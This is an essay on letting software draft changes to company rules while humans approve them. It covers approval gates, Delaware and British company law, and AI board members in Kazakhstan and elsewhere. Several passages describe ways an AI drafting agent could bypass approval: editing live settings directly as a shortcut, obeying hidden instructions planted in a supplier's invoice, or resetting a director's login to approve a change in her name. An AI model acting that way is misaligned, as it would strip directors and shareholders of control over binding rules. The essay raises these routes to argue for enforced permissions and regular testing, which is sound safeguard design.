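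Each version gets three of the four right, so someone who saw only a summary score could think that nothing had changed, even though the versions disagree about half of the contracts. The same can happen with much more accurate systems. Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard put the accuracy of well-tuned document extraction at over 92 per cent, citing an OpenAI page about one of its customers. Two versions that each answered 92 of the same 100 yes-or-no cases correctly could disagree on as many as 16, if they made their mistakes on different cases. Directors therefore need to see the individual cases on which the versions disagree.

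Language models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next, as Horner and colleagues found when translating legal texts. The company should run each version several times on every case, or it may mistake random variation for a change.

Two versions of a rule can agree on every test case and still disagree on other contracts. If they agree on 300 contracts drawn at random from the company's past business, the company can be about 95 per cent confident that they would disagree on fewer than 1 in 100 contracts of the same kind. For a company that signs 5,000 contracts a year, that could still mean nearly 50 contracts. The estimate doesn't cover new kinds of contract, so someone has to keep adding test cases. Forecasting how a change would affect the business is a separate task.

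The comparison also requires access to both versions at once. If the supplier withdraws the old model, the directors can reject its successor but can't keep the rule as it was. They would have to find another model or return the work to people, so the company should negotiate a notice period before it relies on the system.

### Cases at the border

Under this wider definition, the company can recalculate dividends and adjust an indexed limit without fresh approval. It needs approval from an authorised human to narrow the meaning of "material", switch to a model that gives different answers or adopt a learned threshold. Other cases are less clear.

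A rule may leave open a question that nobody has answered before, such as whether a free trial can be a material contract. Deciding the question for a single trial is an application of the rule. A standing instruction to treat all free trials as material is better seen as a change, because it settles future cases that the authorised rule had left open. Language models blur this distinction because a model will probably classify similar trials the same way, even if nobody has instructed it to.

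Repairs are also hard to classify. If the approved guidance already treats contracts that expose customer data as material, a new version that correctly flags them restores the rule without changing it. But someone has to judge that the old answer was a mistake, and an engineer could describe almost any reinterpretation as a bug fix. It is safer to require approval for disputed repairs.

A replacement model that agrees with the old one on every test may not change the rule, but the company can't be sure. Having someone approve each replacement is cautious but adds work. Two further questions are which changes need individual approval and how to handle many small changes that add up.

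People can also change a rule by reinterpreting it. If the company's lawyer starts to read "material" more narrowly after a court decision, she changes what the plant manager may do, just as the engineer's edit did. Companies have long tolerated this, partly because a lawyer can explain her reading and colleagues can challenge it, whereas a new prompt can affect every contract overnight. As written, the fourth rule applies to her too. The board could require approval for her standing instructions but let her decide individual cases.

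## The argument that software proposes and humans enact

If a company has recorded its rules as data and decided what counts as a change to them, software could prepare each change and people could decide whether it takes effect. Preparation mostly takes constant attention and patience with detail, but a change has to be enacted by someone who has the authority to decide and must answer for the result.

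### The procedure step by step

When a $60,000 part leads the plant manager to split orders, a full procedure for changing the $50,000 limit has nine steps.

| Step | Who does it | What happens to the spending limit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Software | Reads every purchase order and detects nine split orders in three months |
| Draft | Software | Writes a new limit of $60,000, with reasons and a starting date |
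| Evaluate | Software | Checks that the board may make this change and that no higher rule forbids it |
| Simulate | Software | Reruns last year's orders and finds that 31 more would have gone through without approval |
| Present | Software | Shows the directors both limits, the evidence and the main risks |
| Authorise | Humans | The directors approve the draft, reject it or send it back |
| Enact | Humans | The company secretary releases the signed resolution, and the new limit applies from 1 December |
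| Verify | Separate software and a human | A second program checks that only the limit has changed, and an auditor later reviews the orders |
| Reverse, if needed | Humans | The board restores the $50,000 limit |

A board vote on a spending limit can both authorise and enact the change, so the two are easy to confuse. They are clearly separate for the dividend formula, because the directors and shareholders authorise the amendment and the filing with the state enacts it. A program can do the mechanical part of enactment, such as copying the new spending limit into the purchasing system on 1 December, as long as it acts only on the directors' signatures.

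Restoring the old limit changes what the plant manager may do, so it needs approval like any other change. The board can save time by deciding in advance, for example by resolving that the limit returns to $50,000 if the plant exceeds its quarterly budget by 10 per cent. Software could then restore the old limit at once, because it would only be applying the board's resolution. Neither method recovers money the plant has already spent.

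In the *Scaling Corporate Work* section of *Corporation as Code*, Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard describe much the same routine for company paperwork. An AI agent monitors the company's records, identifies approaching deadlines and prepares the filings for the founder to review and approve. But most questions in an annual report to the state have right answers that a reviewer can check, whereas reasonable directors can disagree about a spending limit.

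### Where the division of labour comes from

In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) gave the classic account of why organisations divide decisions in this way. They wanted to explain how large companies survive when the people who run them are mostly spending other people's money. They split a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing how to use resources or structure contracts), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying them out) and monitoring (measuring how well the decision-makers performed and rewarding them accordingly).

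Fama and Jensen call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". Their central claim is that an organisation needs to separate the two when its managers don't bear most of the gains and losses from their decisions. Nobody should have exclusive power over both for the same decision. Auditors similarly recommend that an employee who bills customers should not also receive or record the payments.

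A company's board doesn't know enough to make every decision, even though having it do so could prevent abuse. The plant manager knows which pump is about to fail, and passing all such knowledge up to the directors would be slow and expensive. Fama and Jensen's answer is to let the people with detailed knowledge propose and carry out decisions while others approve and check them. This separation matters less in a small firm whose owner makes the decisions, because she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

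The main alternative to separating the steps is therefore to make the decision-maker an owner, but this doesn't work for software, which has no wealth to lose. Even a founder who owns her whole company has a separation problem once an AI agent starts drafting the company's rules, because the agent doesn't bear the losses from a bad rule.

Software might not need this kind of control if it simply did what people told it to. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, expect automated decisions to reduce the cost of keeping managers faithful to shareholders, because automated processes "do not lack fidelity". Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *How to Count AIs*, disagree about AI agents, whose goals emerge from training, prompts and accumulated memories that no human fully controls. Both views can be right about different systems. A program that multiplies net profit by 10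 per cent does only that calculation, but an agent told to reduce purchasing delays might keep proposing higher limits because they do reduce delays.

Fama and Jensen's "monitoring" is closest to the verification step in the table, not to the software's reading of purchase orders. If one program drafts a change, installs it and then reports on whether it worked, that program does both management and control. The company should therefore give verification to a different program, a person, or preferably both.

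Fama and Jensen support their theory by finding similar arrangements in large companies, professional partnerships, financial mutuals and nonprofits, all of which have some form of board that ratifies important decisions. That is good evidence that separation is useful among people, but Fama and Jensen wrote long before software could draft a proposal.

### The argument in five premises

The case for letting software propose and humans enact rests on five premises:

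1. A company can separate the preparation of a change from its enactment.
2. A proposal has no effect until someone enacts it.
3. Software prepares changes better or faster than people do.
4. Enactment needs someone whom others can hold to account.
5. Humans can refuse a proposal at tolerable cost.

If all five premises are true, a company can keep its rules more up to date by having software prepare changes, while humans keep authority over what takes effect. There would be little reason to use software if premise 3 were false, and human approval would be a formality without premise 5.

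### Separating preparation from enactment

Delaware company law already separates proposing a charter amendment from enacting it. The board proposes the amendment, and the shareholders accept or reject it. A company's log of changes can also record proposals and enactments separately.

The main doubt is that whoever prepares a change has already settled part of the outcome. Software that monitors purchase orders determines which problems reach the board, and if it drafts a limit of $60,000, the board is less likely to choose $55,000. Fama and Jensen claim only that control is "to some extent" separate from management. They expect senior managers to be the most influential board members because they know the most about the company. So a company can have one party propose changes and another enact them, but the proposer will still have some influence over the decision.

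### Keeping a proposal without effect

A draft that nobody has approved is not legally a rule, but the purchasing system applies whatever limit is in its settings. If the drafting software can edit those settings, the plant manager could start spending $60,000 at a time this afternoon, before the board decides on the new limit next month. The directors could reject the limit when they found out, but the company might still have to pay suppliers who had no reason to doubt the orders.

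The proposer must therefore be technically unable to enact its own proposals. An instruction such as "never change the limit without approval" is not enough. A language model can misinterpret it, and a supplier's invoice could contain hidden instructions to ignore it. The model might also edit the settings directly if that is the quickest way to complete its task. Arbel and colleagues expect capable AI agents to do harmful things at times, without asking or telling anyone, when this advances their goals.

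Access permissions are more reliable because they don't depend on the model's behaviour. The drafting software could be allowed to add files to a list of proposals but not to edit the live rules. The system that holds the live rules would accept a change only if enough directors had signed that exact version, using keys on devices that the drafting software can't reach. Any attempt by the software to raise the limit itself would fail, whether it resulted from a mistake, an attack or a shortcut.

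Indirect routes are harder to close. Software that can't edit the spending limit might still be able to edit the prompt that determines how another program applies it, control the list of authorised signatories, or label a purchase as an emergency exempt from the limit. An AI agent that manages the company's passwords could reset a director's login and approve a proposal in her name. Closing these routes is especially hard for a company that uses one general-purpose agent for everything from purchasing to IT support, because each new permission may give the agent another way around the approval gate.

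Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard accept in *Corporation as Code* that intruders can breach databases and compromise version-control systems. Digital signatures make tampering evident, but someone still has to check them and act on what they find. A company that relies on its drafting software being unable to enact changes without human approval should test this regularly, for instance by telling a copy of the software to raise the limit without approval and checking that it fails.

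A proposal can affect people who know about it even if it cannot take effect without approval. A plant manager who sees a draft limit of $60,000 may delay a purchase until December, and investors may trade on a leaked draft of the dividend formula. The approval gate only controls when a rule changes, so the company has to control separately who sees the drafts.

### Whether software prepares changes better or faster

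Software is faster than a board, since it can read every purchase order on the day someone places it, while the board may not meet for another two months. Beauchamp-Tremblay and Boivin Couillard argue that company records should also be simpler for AI agents to maintain than the large programs the agents already work on, because the format is more constrained and the operations more standardised. That is plausible for issuing shares or appointing directors, but deciding what a spending limit should be isn't a standard operation.

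It is less certain whether software does the work better. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by researchers at INSEAD, a business school in France, and the Wharton School in Pennsylvania. *Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes how they gave seven boards, six of human executives and one of AI chatbots, the same business problem and the same agenda for a two-hour meeting. According to INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the AI board was a simulation in which several agents followed standard board procedures and shared a structured memory.

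Independent human experts and AI assessors rated each board on eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decisions were to implement, collective learning, participation, use of facts, fairness of the process, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI board scored higher on almost all of them. The assessors found that the human boards repeatedly discussed their options without settling on a strategy and made little use of the papers they had received beforehand. The AI board cited figures from the papers, resolved discrepancies between them and added contingencies and next steps to its decisions. It was weaker at the informal and interpersonal parts of governance, such as building trust.

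Stern reports the assessors' comments but no numerical scores, so his account doesn't show how large the gap was. One AI board discussing one case is a very small sample. Some of the assessors were AI systems, which may rate text more highly when it resembles their own. Most importantly, the assessors rated how well the boards deliberated, and a clear, well-organised discussion can still reach a bad decision.

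The AI board's strengths were largely those needed to prepare a proposal, such as reading all the papers and working out the details. But it also did better on decision quality, which someone could cite as a reason to let software decide too. The researchers concluded that AI boards won't replace human ones but can already help them test options and find blind spots. Valery Yakubovich of Wharton, one of the two lead researchers, told Stern that he can't foresee a time when people will be sure that AI won't make major mistakes, and that a single mistake can escalate quickly.

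Language models did much worse in a simulation of long-term financial management. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) tested 11 models on allocating a company's resources under uncertainty. The company survived in only 16 per cent of the models' attempts, and five models failed every time. It survived every time under two senior finance professionals, who had more than 8 and more than 14 years' experience. They scored $152.2 million, nearly double the best model's $78.8 million. They also closed the company's books steadily, about 120 times, while most models departed sharply from this pattern. Two people are a small comparison group, and models have improved since the paper appeared in March. But the result suggests that good analysis in a single meeting doesn't guarantee good judgement over a long period.

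In a 2024 simulation with 344 participants, researchers at Cambridge Judge Business School found that AI performed impressively as a chief executive but couldn't take on the full responsibility of the job.

None of these studies tested whether software can redraft a governance rule. They support using software to gather evidence and compare options, and they give some reason for caution when a change has effects over several years. For a simple rule such as the spending limit, where most of the delay comes from noticing the problem, a company could get most of the benefit from monitoring alone.

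### Whether enactment needs accountability

Shareholders can remove a director, and a court can sometimes make her pay for a breach of duty. Fama and Jensen argue that outside directors also have reputations to protect, because most hold important jobs elsewhere and would lose standing if the company's controls failed. Software has no job or savings at risk. If a model lowers the quorum with disastrous results, the company can delete it, but that doesn't compensate the shareholders.

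A critic can accept all this and still deny that a human must approve each change. A factory owner is responsible for a machine that injures someone, even though she didn't approve each of its movements. Similarly, if a company's owners had to pay for the damage that automated rule changes caused, they would still be accountable without approving each change, and they would have a strong reason to choose good software and restrict what it could do.

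This works better for harms that money can repair. Suppose software lowers the example company's quorum from five directors to three, and two directors then vote to close a plant. Compensation might cover the financial loss, but it wouldn't reopen the plant or give the absent directors their say. Requiring approval beforehand lets someone stop the change and identifies who chose to allow it.

Those people can also be less accountable than they seem. A Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, so a director who approves a bad rule without reading it may risk little of her own money.

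### Whether humans can afford to refuse

Under an approval gate, doing nothing has the same effect as refusing. If the directors ignore the proposed limit of $60,000, the old limit stays in force and the plant manager has to ask head office before buying the part. That may delay the purchase by a day or two. The company has already operated under the old rule, so keeping it a little longer will usually be tolerable.

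Reviewing proposals also takes time, and software can produce almost any number of them. If it sent the board 40 a month and each took 15 minutes to review, every director would spend ten hours a month on them, which is a lot for a part-time role. The company could cap the number of proposals or pass minor ones to an officer. Otherwise the directors will probably start approving proposals they haven't read, and refusing one on its merits would then take more effort than approving it.

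The board could also find it harder to refuse changes as the company comes to depend on the software. After five years of automated drafting, perhaps nobody on the staff will remember how to write a quorum rule or work out the consequences of a new dividend formula. Like Delaware shareholders voting on a charter amendment, the board could reject a draft but would struggle to propose a better one. To avoid this, the company would have to keep people who can draft rules without the software, which would reduce the savings from automation.

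Directors might also worry that a week of review puts their company at a disadvantage if rivals let software change their rules immediately. INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* ends with a prediction that companies that integrate AI into governance will outpace those that don't. For most governance rules, the worry about review seems exaggerated, because speed matters more for decisions made under a rule, such as which pump to buy today. Software can already make those decisions quickly within a limit that people change slowly.

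### Letting software enact as well

Some scholars have explored arrangements that give software more authority. Armour and Eidenmüller expect the earliest examples to be "self-driving subsidiaries", parent-owned companies that perform one narrow function without human directors. In 2020 they thought such a company could run on little more than existing technology if the law did not require human directors.

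Armour and Eidenmüller also identify the main problem, which is that directors' liability for poor oversight has no force in a company without directors. The parent's investors can still complain to the parent's board, but an outsider harmed by the subsidiary may find no human to hold responsible, so a parent might set up such subsidiaries to avoid liability. They consider having the controlling algorithms assessed in advance and making the company liable even without fault, with compulsory insurance. Another option is to make shareholders pay for the harm in proportion to their holdings, without any upper limit.

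A narrow subsidiary is probably the best case for letting software enact changes, because it has one shareholder, few rules and no board politics. But Armour and Eidenmüller's remedies mainly protect outsiders, so they would do less for preferred shareholders if a company's software rewrote the dividend formula.

Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries*, as described in Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), takes a middle position. It proposes that AI agents serve as independent directors but remain a minority on the board, with a role somewhere between a human director and a tool. Li hopes they would make boards more independent and the quality of governance more consistent. The law would have to stop requiring every director to be human, and Li suggests that it also set a minimum number of human directors. Some organisations have already moved in this direction. Kazakhstan's national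 wealth fund, for example, appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director in October 2025, according to INSEAD's summary.

A minority of the board can still decide a vote if some directors are absent. Suppose two of the example company's nine directors were AI systems with votes, and they attended every meeting. If only three humans joined them, the board would have its quorum of five, and the two AI directors would need one human vote to change the spending limit or the bylaws. Li's proposal would therefore need another rule, such as requiring a majority of all the human directors to approve any change to the company's rules. Heminway is not persuaded to seek an AI colleague for the boards she serves on.

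Arbel and colleagues go further with the "Algorithmic Corporation", which humans own but AI systems run. Its acts have legal effect only if they carry a secure digital certificate. This resembles an approval gate, except that the owner gives the certificate to an AI manager, which can then grant limited permissions to other AI systems. Arbel and colleagues mainly want to be able to trace each act to a responsible owner. They also think that AI systems which control property will respond to legal penalties, because losing the property would frustrate the systems' goals. An owner could presumably keep a separate certificate for changes to the company's rules and let the AI manager handle everything else.

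Delaware is considering whether to allow AI-run companies. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez propose an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), in which an AI agent would manage day-to-day affairs. Its single owner would have to give it enough capital but would not otherwise be liable for its debts, except in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking. AICs could operate only within a supervised 30-month trial, and officials could suspend them or ask a court to dissolve them. The Delaware General Assembly's June draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would require each applicant to swear that it can terminate its AI agent. Spotlight Delaware expects legislators to introduce the bill next year.

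The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the proposal has a conflict of interest, because one of its two authors would run the scheme and the other founded the company building it. Jenkins (2026) asks why anyone would create an entity that protects the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, from liability. Even so, humans would still decide who may take part and when an agent must stop. But the power to shut an agent down is much weaker than an approval gate, because officials can use it only after they have noticed a problem.

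### Keeping software out of management decisions

The opposite view is that a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it accountable. This argument appears on a popular slide commonly attributed to a 1979 IBM training presentation. Most defenders of the approval gate would agree with it, and would add that software which only drafts a new spending limit hasn't made the decision.

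Fama and Jensen count initiating a proposal as part of decision management, so a strict reader could answer that reply by saying that drafting is already management work. The slide's reason doesn't support this objection, because directors who approve the draft can be held accountable for the new limit, whoever wrote it. The objection needs a different reason, such as the fear that directors will defer to the software.

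A complete ban would also be hard to apply. Directors already use general-purpose AI tools to prepare for meetings, and Heminway asks how different that is from having an AI system on the board. A more practical precaution would be to let software monitor how a rule is working but leave the drafting to people. For the spending limit, the software would report the split orders and a director would choose the new figure. This would slow the company only slightly, and the directors would have to think about the number themselves.

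## Who may lawfully authorise a change

If software drafts a new quorum rule, somebody with legal authority still has to approve it. Delaware law requires directors who approve it to be human and to inform themselves before they vote. Shareholders don't have to meet either requirement, and the law barely regulates who or what prepares the draft.

### Directors have to be human

Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires every director to be a "natural person", meaning a human being. This excludes companies, which are only legal persons, and AI systems, which are neither natural nor legal persons. If the example company's shareholders elected an AI system to the board, the election would have no effect, and a meeting of four human directors and the AI system would be one director short of the quorum of five. A shareholder who disputes an appointment can ask the Court of Chancery to rule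 on it under section 225.

A director can't avoid this rule by letting software vote for her. Delaware courts have long held that directors may not vote by proxy, because shareholders elect them for their own judgement. She may sign a consent in advance, but it must take effect within 60 days, so she can't give standing approval to whatever the software drafts next year.

Section 141(a) may leave a gap, because it lets a charter transfer the board's powers to another "person or persons" without requiring them to be natural persons. A charter could arguably give a second company the power to set spending limits. If an AI agent ran that company with no human in charge, software would in effect set the limits. This is more a theoretical possibility than a practical plan, because the shareholders would first have to vote for such a charter.

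British law is looser. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person, but the others may be companies, so two corporate directors could outvote the only human on a board of three. Parliament legislated for a near-total ban on corporate directors in 2015, but successive governments were slow to bring it into force.

Neither country requires shareholders to be human. Companies, pension funds and investment funds all own shares, and a fund may cast its votes by applying a written policy that software could follow. Shareholders may also generally vote in their own interest without studying the proposal. The law therefore guarantees human approval of only some changes at the example company.

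| Change to | Board vote, which only humans can cast | Shareholder vote, which companies and funds can cast |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Needed, unless the board has delegated the decision | Not needed |
| Quorum | Enough on its own | Enough on its own |
| Dividend formula | Needed | Needed |

The weak point is the quorum. If a few large funds held most of the shares and their software cast the votes, they could change the quorum without any human considering the change. The example company's fourth rule would help only if it specified who the authorised human is when a fund votes.

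### Judgement that directors can't give away

Directors can delegate a great deal, since no board could run a factory itself. But Delaware courts don't allow what lawyers call abdication, where directors give up their own judgement on the most important matters.

In *Grimes v. Donald* (1996), a shareholder accused the board of DSC Communications of abdicating its authority to the chief executive. The chief executive's contract let him treat himself as dismissed, and collect a large payment, if he believed in good faith that the board was interfering unreasonably. The shareholder argued that the directors would no longer dare to overrule the chief executive. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that a business decision isn't an abdication merely because it limits the board's freedom to act later.

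By that reasoning, the example company's board could safely link the spending limit to inflation, because the directors would have chosen the formula and could repeal it. A resolution to adopt whatever limit the software recommends would be harder to defend, though a court might tolerate it for a sum as small as $50,000. Bylaws are a clearer case. The board can't let even a committee of its own directors change them, so it could hardly let a program do so.

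Section 173 of the Companies Act similarly requires British directors to exercise independent judgement. They may still follow an agreement that the company has properly made, even if it restricts their later choices. In *Re Barings plc (No 5)* (1999), which followed the collapse of a bank after one trader's losses, the High Court held that directors must still supervise the tasks they delegate.

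### Relying on an AI system's advice

A director can't inspect every purchase order. Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code fully protects her if she relies in good faith on the company's records, or on information and opinions from its officers, employees and board committees. She may also rely on any other person, such as an outside accountant, if she reasonably believes that the matter is within that person's expertise and the company selected them with reasonable care.

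An AI system doesn't fit easily into this list. A law firm's article on Mondaq argues that the protection assumes human expertise and accountability, and that an AI system isn't a "person" who can exercise professional judgement or take legal responsibility. Directors would therefore have to rely on the people who use the system and check its output. For example, they can rely on the head of finance if she tests the software's case for a $60,000 limit and recommends it, but if the software sends its report straight to the board, no person has taken responsibility for the recommendation.

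The article cites no court decision, and the argument has gaps. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on company records and doesn't require that a person compiled them, and Delaware companies may keep their records in databases. Directors could probably rely on a program's count of nine split orders if they had no reason to doubt it. But the program's advice to raise the limit by $10,000 is an opinion, and storing it in a database wouldn't make it a record of fact.

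Delaware's general definition of "person" also includes companies, so a board might claim that it relied on the software's supplier. The board would then have to explain why it thought the supplier was an expert on this plant's purchasing. That would be difficult if the supplier's terms of service disclaimed the output's accuracy, as such terms commonly do.

A director can lose the protection of section 141(e) without breaching a duty. If she reads the software's report, compares it with a sample of orders and questions the plant manager, she has informed herself, whatever the report's legal status. But she can't defend her vote by pointing to the report alone.

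### Smith v. Van Gorkom

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors had breached their duty of care by approving a deal they knew too little about. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, had negotiated its sale to the investor Jay Pritzker for $55 a share. He called a Saturday board meeting without telling most of the directors its purpose, and described the deal in a 20-minute speech.

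The directors had no written summary and no valuation of the company, and copies of the agreement arrived too late for them to study. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, at a party he was hosting, without reading it.

The court found the directors grossly negligent by three votes to two, even though they were experienced in business and the price was 48 per cent above the last market price. They argued that section 141(e) protected them because they had relied on Van Gorkom and the chief financial officer. The court replied that a report must deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's speech didn't qualify, because he didn't know the essential terms of the agreement he was describing.

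The chief financial officer's figures didn't help either, because he had studied whether the company's cash flow could repay a buyer's borrowing at various prices, not what the company was worth. A board could easily make the same mistake with software. If a simulation shows that 31 more orders would have gone through under a $60,000 limit, the directors still don't know whether those purchases were sensible.

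Holders of nearly 70 per cent of Trans Union's shares voted for the sale, but the vote didn't protect the directors because the shareholders hadn't received all the important facts. The case later settled for $23.5 million. A board that wants to change a dividend formula must therefore understand the amendment for itself and explain it properly to the shareholders. If it copies a misleading summary from the software into the voting papers, the shareholders' approval may not protect the directors.

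A court would expect far less preparation for a $10,000 change to a spending limit than for the sale of a whole company, which is about the biggest decision a board can make. In 1986, Delaware's legislature responded to Smith v. Van Gorkom by allowing charter clauses that spare careless directors from paying damages. A court can still block a careless decision, and the clauses don't cover bad faith. In 2006, in litigation over the Walt Disney Company, the Delaware Supreme Court held that bad faith includes deliberately ignoring a known duty. A director who approves everything the software sends her, knowing that she has read none of it, might well be acting in bad faith.

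### Kazakhstan's AI board member

SKAI, the AI system with a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's national wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, is a practical test of the natural-person rule. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) calls it a "digital independent member" that analyses regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other material the fund has accumulated. SKAI first took part in a board meeting when the board reviewed the fund's results for nine months of 2025, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

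By January 2026 SKAI had taken part in six meetings, the fund's head of digitalisation said at a briefing (BAQ.KZ, 2026, *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"*). Each meeting had three to seven items, so SKAI had considered between 18 and 42. It gives an opinion on every item and votes on that basis. It had voted for almost everything, and so had the human directors. This record is little help in assessing the quality of SKAI's judgement, because a program that always voted yes would have produced nearly the same one.

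Kazakhstan's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful. It said so in a reply to QAMS, an association of minority shareholders, which published the letter. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes the main passages. Under article 54 of the country's law on joint-stock companies, only a natural person may be a director. The regulator said the rule is mandatory for all such companies, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director needs professional judgement and must bear personal and fiduciary responsibility.

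The fund nevertheless kept SKAI. Its railway company filed a draft listing document in Hong Kong in 2026. The section *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder* describes SKAI as "an additional member on a pilot basis", appointed by the government, the fund's sole shareholder. Birchall reported in November that SKAI was still on the board. Calling the appointment a pilot doesn't answer the regulator's objection, because the passages TASS quotes contain no exception for trials.

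According to the Hong Kong document, six humans sit on the board with SKAI. If they split evenly, SKAI's vote could decide the matter, unless the fund's rules give the chairman a casting vote. A court might then have to rule on whether the decision was valid, but this may never happen because the directors agree on almost everything. A shareholder would usually bring the challenge, and the fund's only shareholder appointed SKAI. A Delaware corporation with thousands of shareholders would probably face a lawsuit much sooner.

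The fund could have kept SKAI's written opinions and dropped its vote. That would have removed the regulator's main objection and, judging by the voting record up to January, probably would not have changed any decision. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think a company gains much from letting software vote as well as advise.

SKAI's future now depends partly on a wider overhaul. Smolina (2026) reports in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* that investigators detained the fund's chief executive in November 2026 on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. A new chief executive took over on 1 December, and the president demanded reform proposals within a month. The fund had promised that SKAI would make its governance more transparent. Nobody has yet established what happened or whether the board could have seen it, so the detention doesn't prove that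 SKAI failed.

### Argentina's automated companies

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced a more radical plan, for "non-human corporations" run by AI. He wrote in the *Financial Times* that their AI agents or robots would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments", according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA. The bill is less radical than his article suggests.

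Article 14 of the bill, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an automated company as one that operates through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations. If those systems harm outsiders, the company pays from its own assets. Corporate lawyers told CNA that the company must still have a human administrator to oversee it. Administrators may use AI to make decisions if they supervise the outcome. Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, said that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers.

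Most of the bill's provisions are defaults that a company's own articles can replace, according to El Día's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. If the requirement for a human administrator is one of them, a company could opt out of it. But the lawyers who spoke to CNA treated the administrator as compulsory, which is the more natural reading of a safeguard.

The bill would also give DAOs a legal form. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* that even a DAO would need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. But the DAO's own program could set its rules for governance and decision-making, so the required humans might have to sign documents and pay debts without being able to veto a change to the rules.

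Stanciuc adds that human shareholders would be optional. The government's draft from May, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), defines a company as one or more persons who commit to contributing to it. Those persons could presumably be other companies, so the definition doesn't guarantee a human owner.

The bill had apparently not become law by December 2026. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the governing party revived the debate in a Senate committee in August. On 19 August the committee was still hearing experts, and its chair called another session for the following week. Much of the opposition was unrelated to AI. Officials from two provinces told the committee that the bill would intrude on provincial powers, and the senate of a third, Corrientes, expressed the same concern in its *Resolución Nº 14*.

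Congress's ordinary session closed on 30 November. The executive could still put the bill on the agenda of an extraordinary session, since it decides what Congress debates there (Perfil, *Vandalismo rural y bullying*). In July the government told CNA that no companies or investments were yet connected to the plan, so the bill is evidence of what a government keen on AI was willing to propose, but not of how automated companies behave.

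### Wyoming's DAOs and Delaware's trial

Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since July 2021. Its original statute allowed an "algorithmically managed" DAO only if people could update, modify or otherwise upgrade the underlying smart contracts. Amendments in 2022 extended this requirement to every smart contract a DAO uses. They also stopped treating an algorithm as a manager in its own right, and gave management to the members, or to the members together with any smart contracts.

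The safeguard addresses a real danger, because a program on a blockchain can be permanent. Suppose a DAO's code required five named people to approve every decision, and one of them died. If nobody could alter the code, the organisation could never make another decision. But a requirement that code be changeable is much weaker than an approval gate. It ensures that someone can correct a bad rule, but does not specify who may do so or whether a human must agree. A DAO could arguably meet it by letting a second program rewrite the first.

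In July 2025, Delaware's governor signed a resolution asking the state's AI commission and the Secretary of State to design a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses can test AI agents under relaxed rules. The plan appears to have led to the draft bill for an "artificial intelligence company". Legislators had not introduced the bill by late 2026, so no trial had begun under it.

The draft would amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code, which includes the rules on limited liability companies and partnerships. The rules on corporations are in Title 8. If the draft became law, all nine directors of the example company would still have to be human, and a business that wanted an AI agent in charge would have to use the new kind of company.

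Texas and Utah are also experimenting, and have set up frameworks for businesses to try out AI. A researcher at the University of Delaware told CNA that such frameworks may call for more human oversight at the beginning of a trial. That is sensible for spotting early faults, but human oversight could then end just as the software starts to face unfamiliar situations.

### What the laws leave open

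Company law in Delaware, Britain and Kazakhstan puts at least one human in a position of responsibility, as would the Argentine bill, but that person's duties vary. A Delaware director has to approve a board decision before it takes effect, whereas the Argentine roles wouldn't require prior approval. An Argentine administrator would have to supervise, which could mean correcting a bad spending limit after the software had applied it, and the promoter of an Argentine DAO might only have to pay. A company that wants a human to approve every change therefore needs its own rule, because it can't rely on a law that merely puts a human in charge.

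None of these laws requires a human to draft the change. A lawyer, a consultant or a program can write a charter amendment. A board can also let software choose which problems to raise, compare the options and write the summary that directors read before voting.

The law affects this work mainly through directors' duty to be informed, which requires them to know what a draft would change and where its figures came from. If the same program found the problem, drafted the solution and assessed the effects, directors may have no independent source to check the draft against, much as Trans Union's board depended on Van Gorkom. Delaware has no general rule requiring a second source, so directors have to decide when to ask for one.

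The law is also unsettled on whether directors must tell shareholders that software drafted an amendment. Directors who ask for shareholders' votes must disclose every fact that a reasonable shareholder would consider important. If the directors checked the new dividend formula carefully and can explain it, the fact that software drafted it may not matter much. But if they relied on the software's forecast of future dividends, shareholders would have good reason to want to know how the software produced that forecast.

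## Evaluating and simulating a proposed change

Directors have to understand a change before they approve it, and testing the draft can help them. A company can check a proposed rule for contradictions with higher rules, which can show that it is invalid. It can also rerun past decisions under the rule to see how the outcomes would have differed if everyone had behaved the same way. Often the board most needs to know how people will behave once the rule changes. A company can simulate their responses, but these are much harder to predict.

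### Checking for contradictions

Suppose software drafts a rule setting a quorum of two for the example company's nine directors. A second program can reject the draft at once, because the statutory minimum for that board is three.

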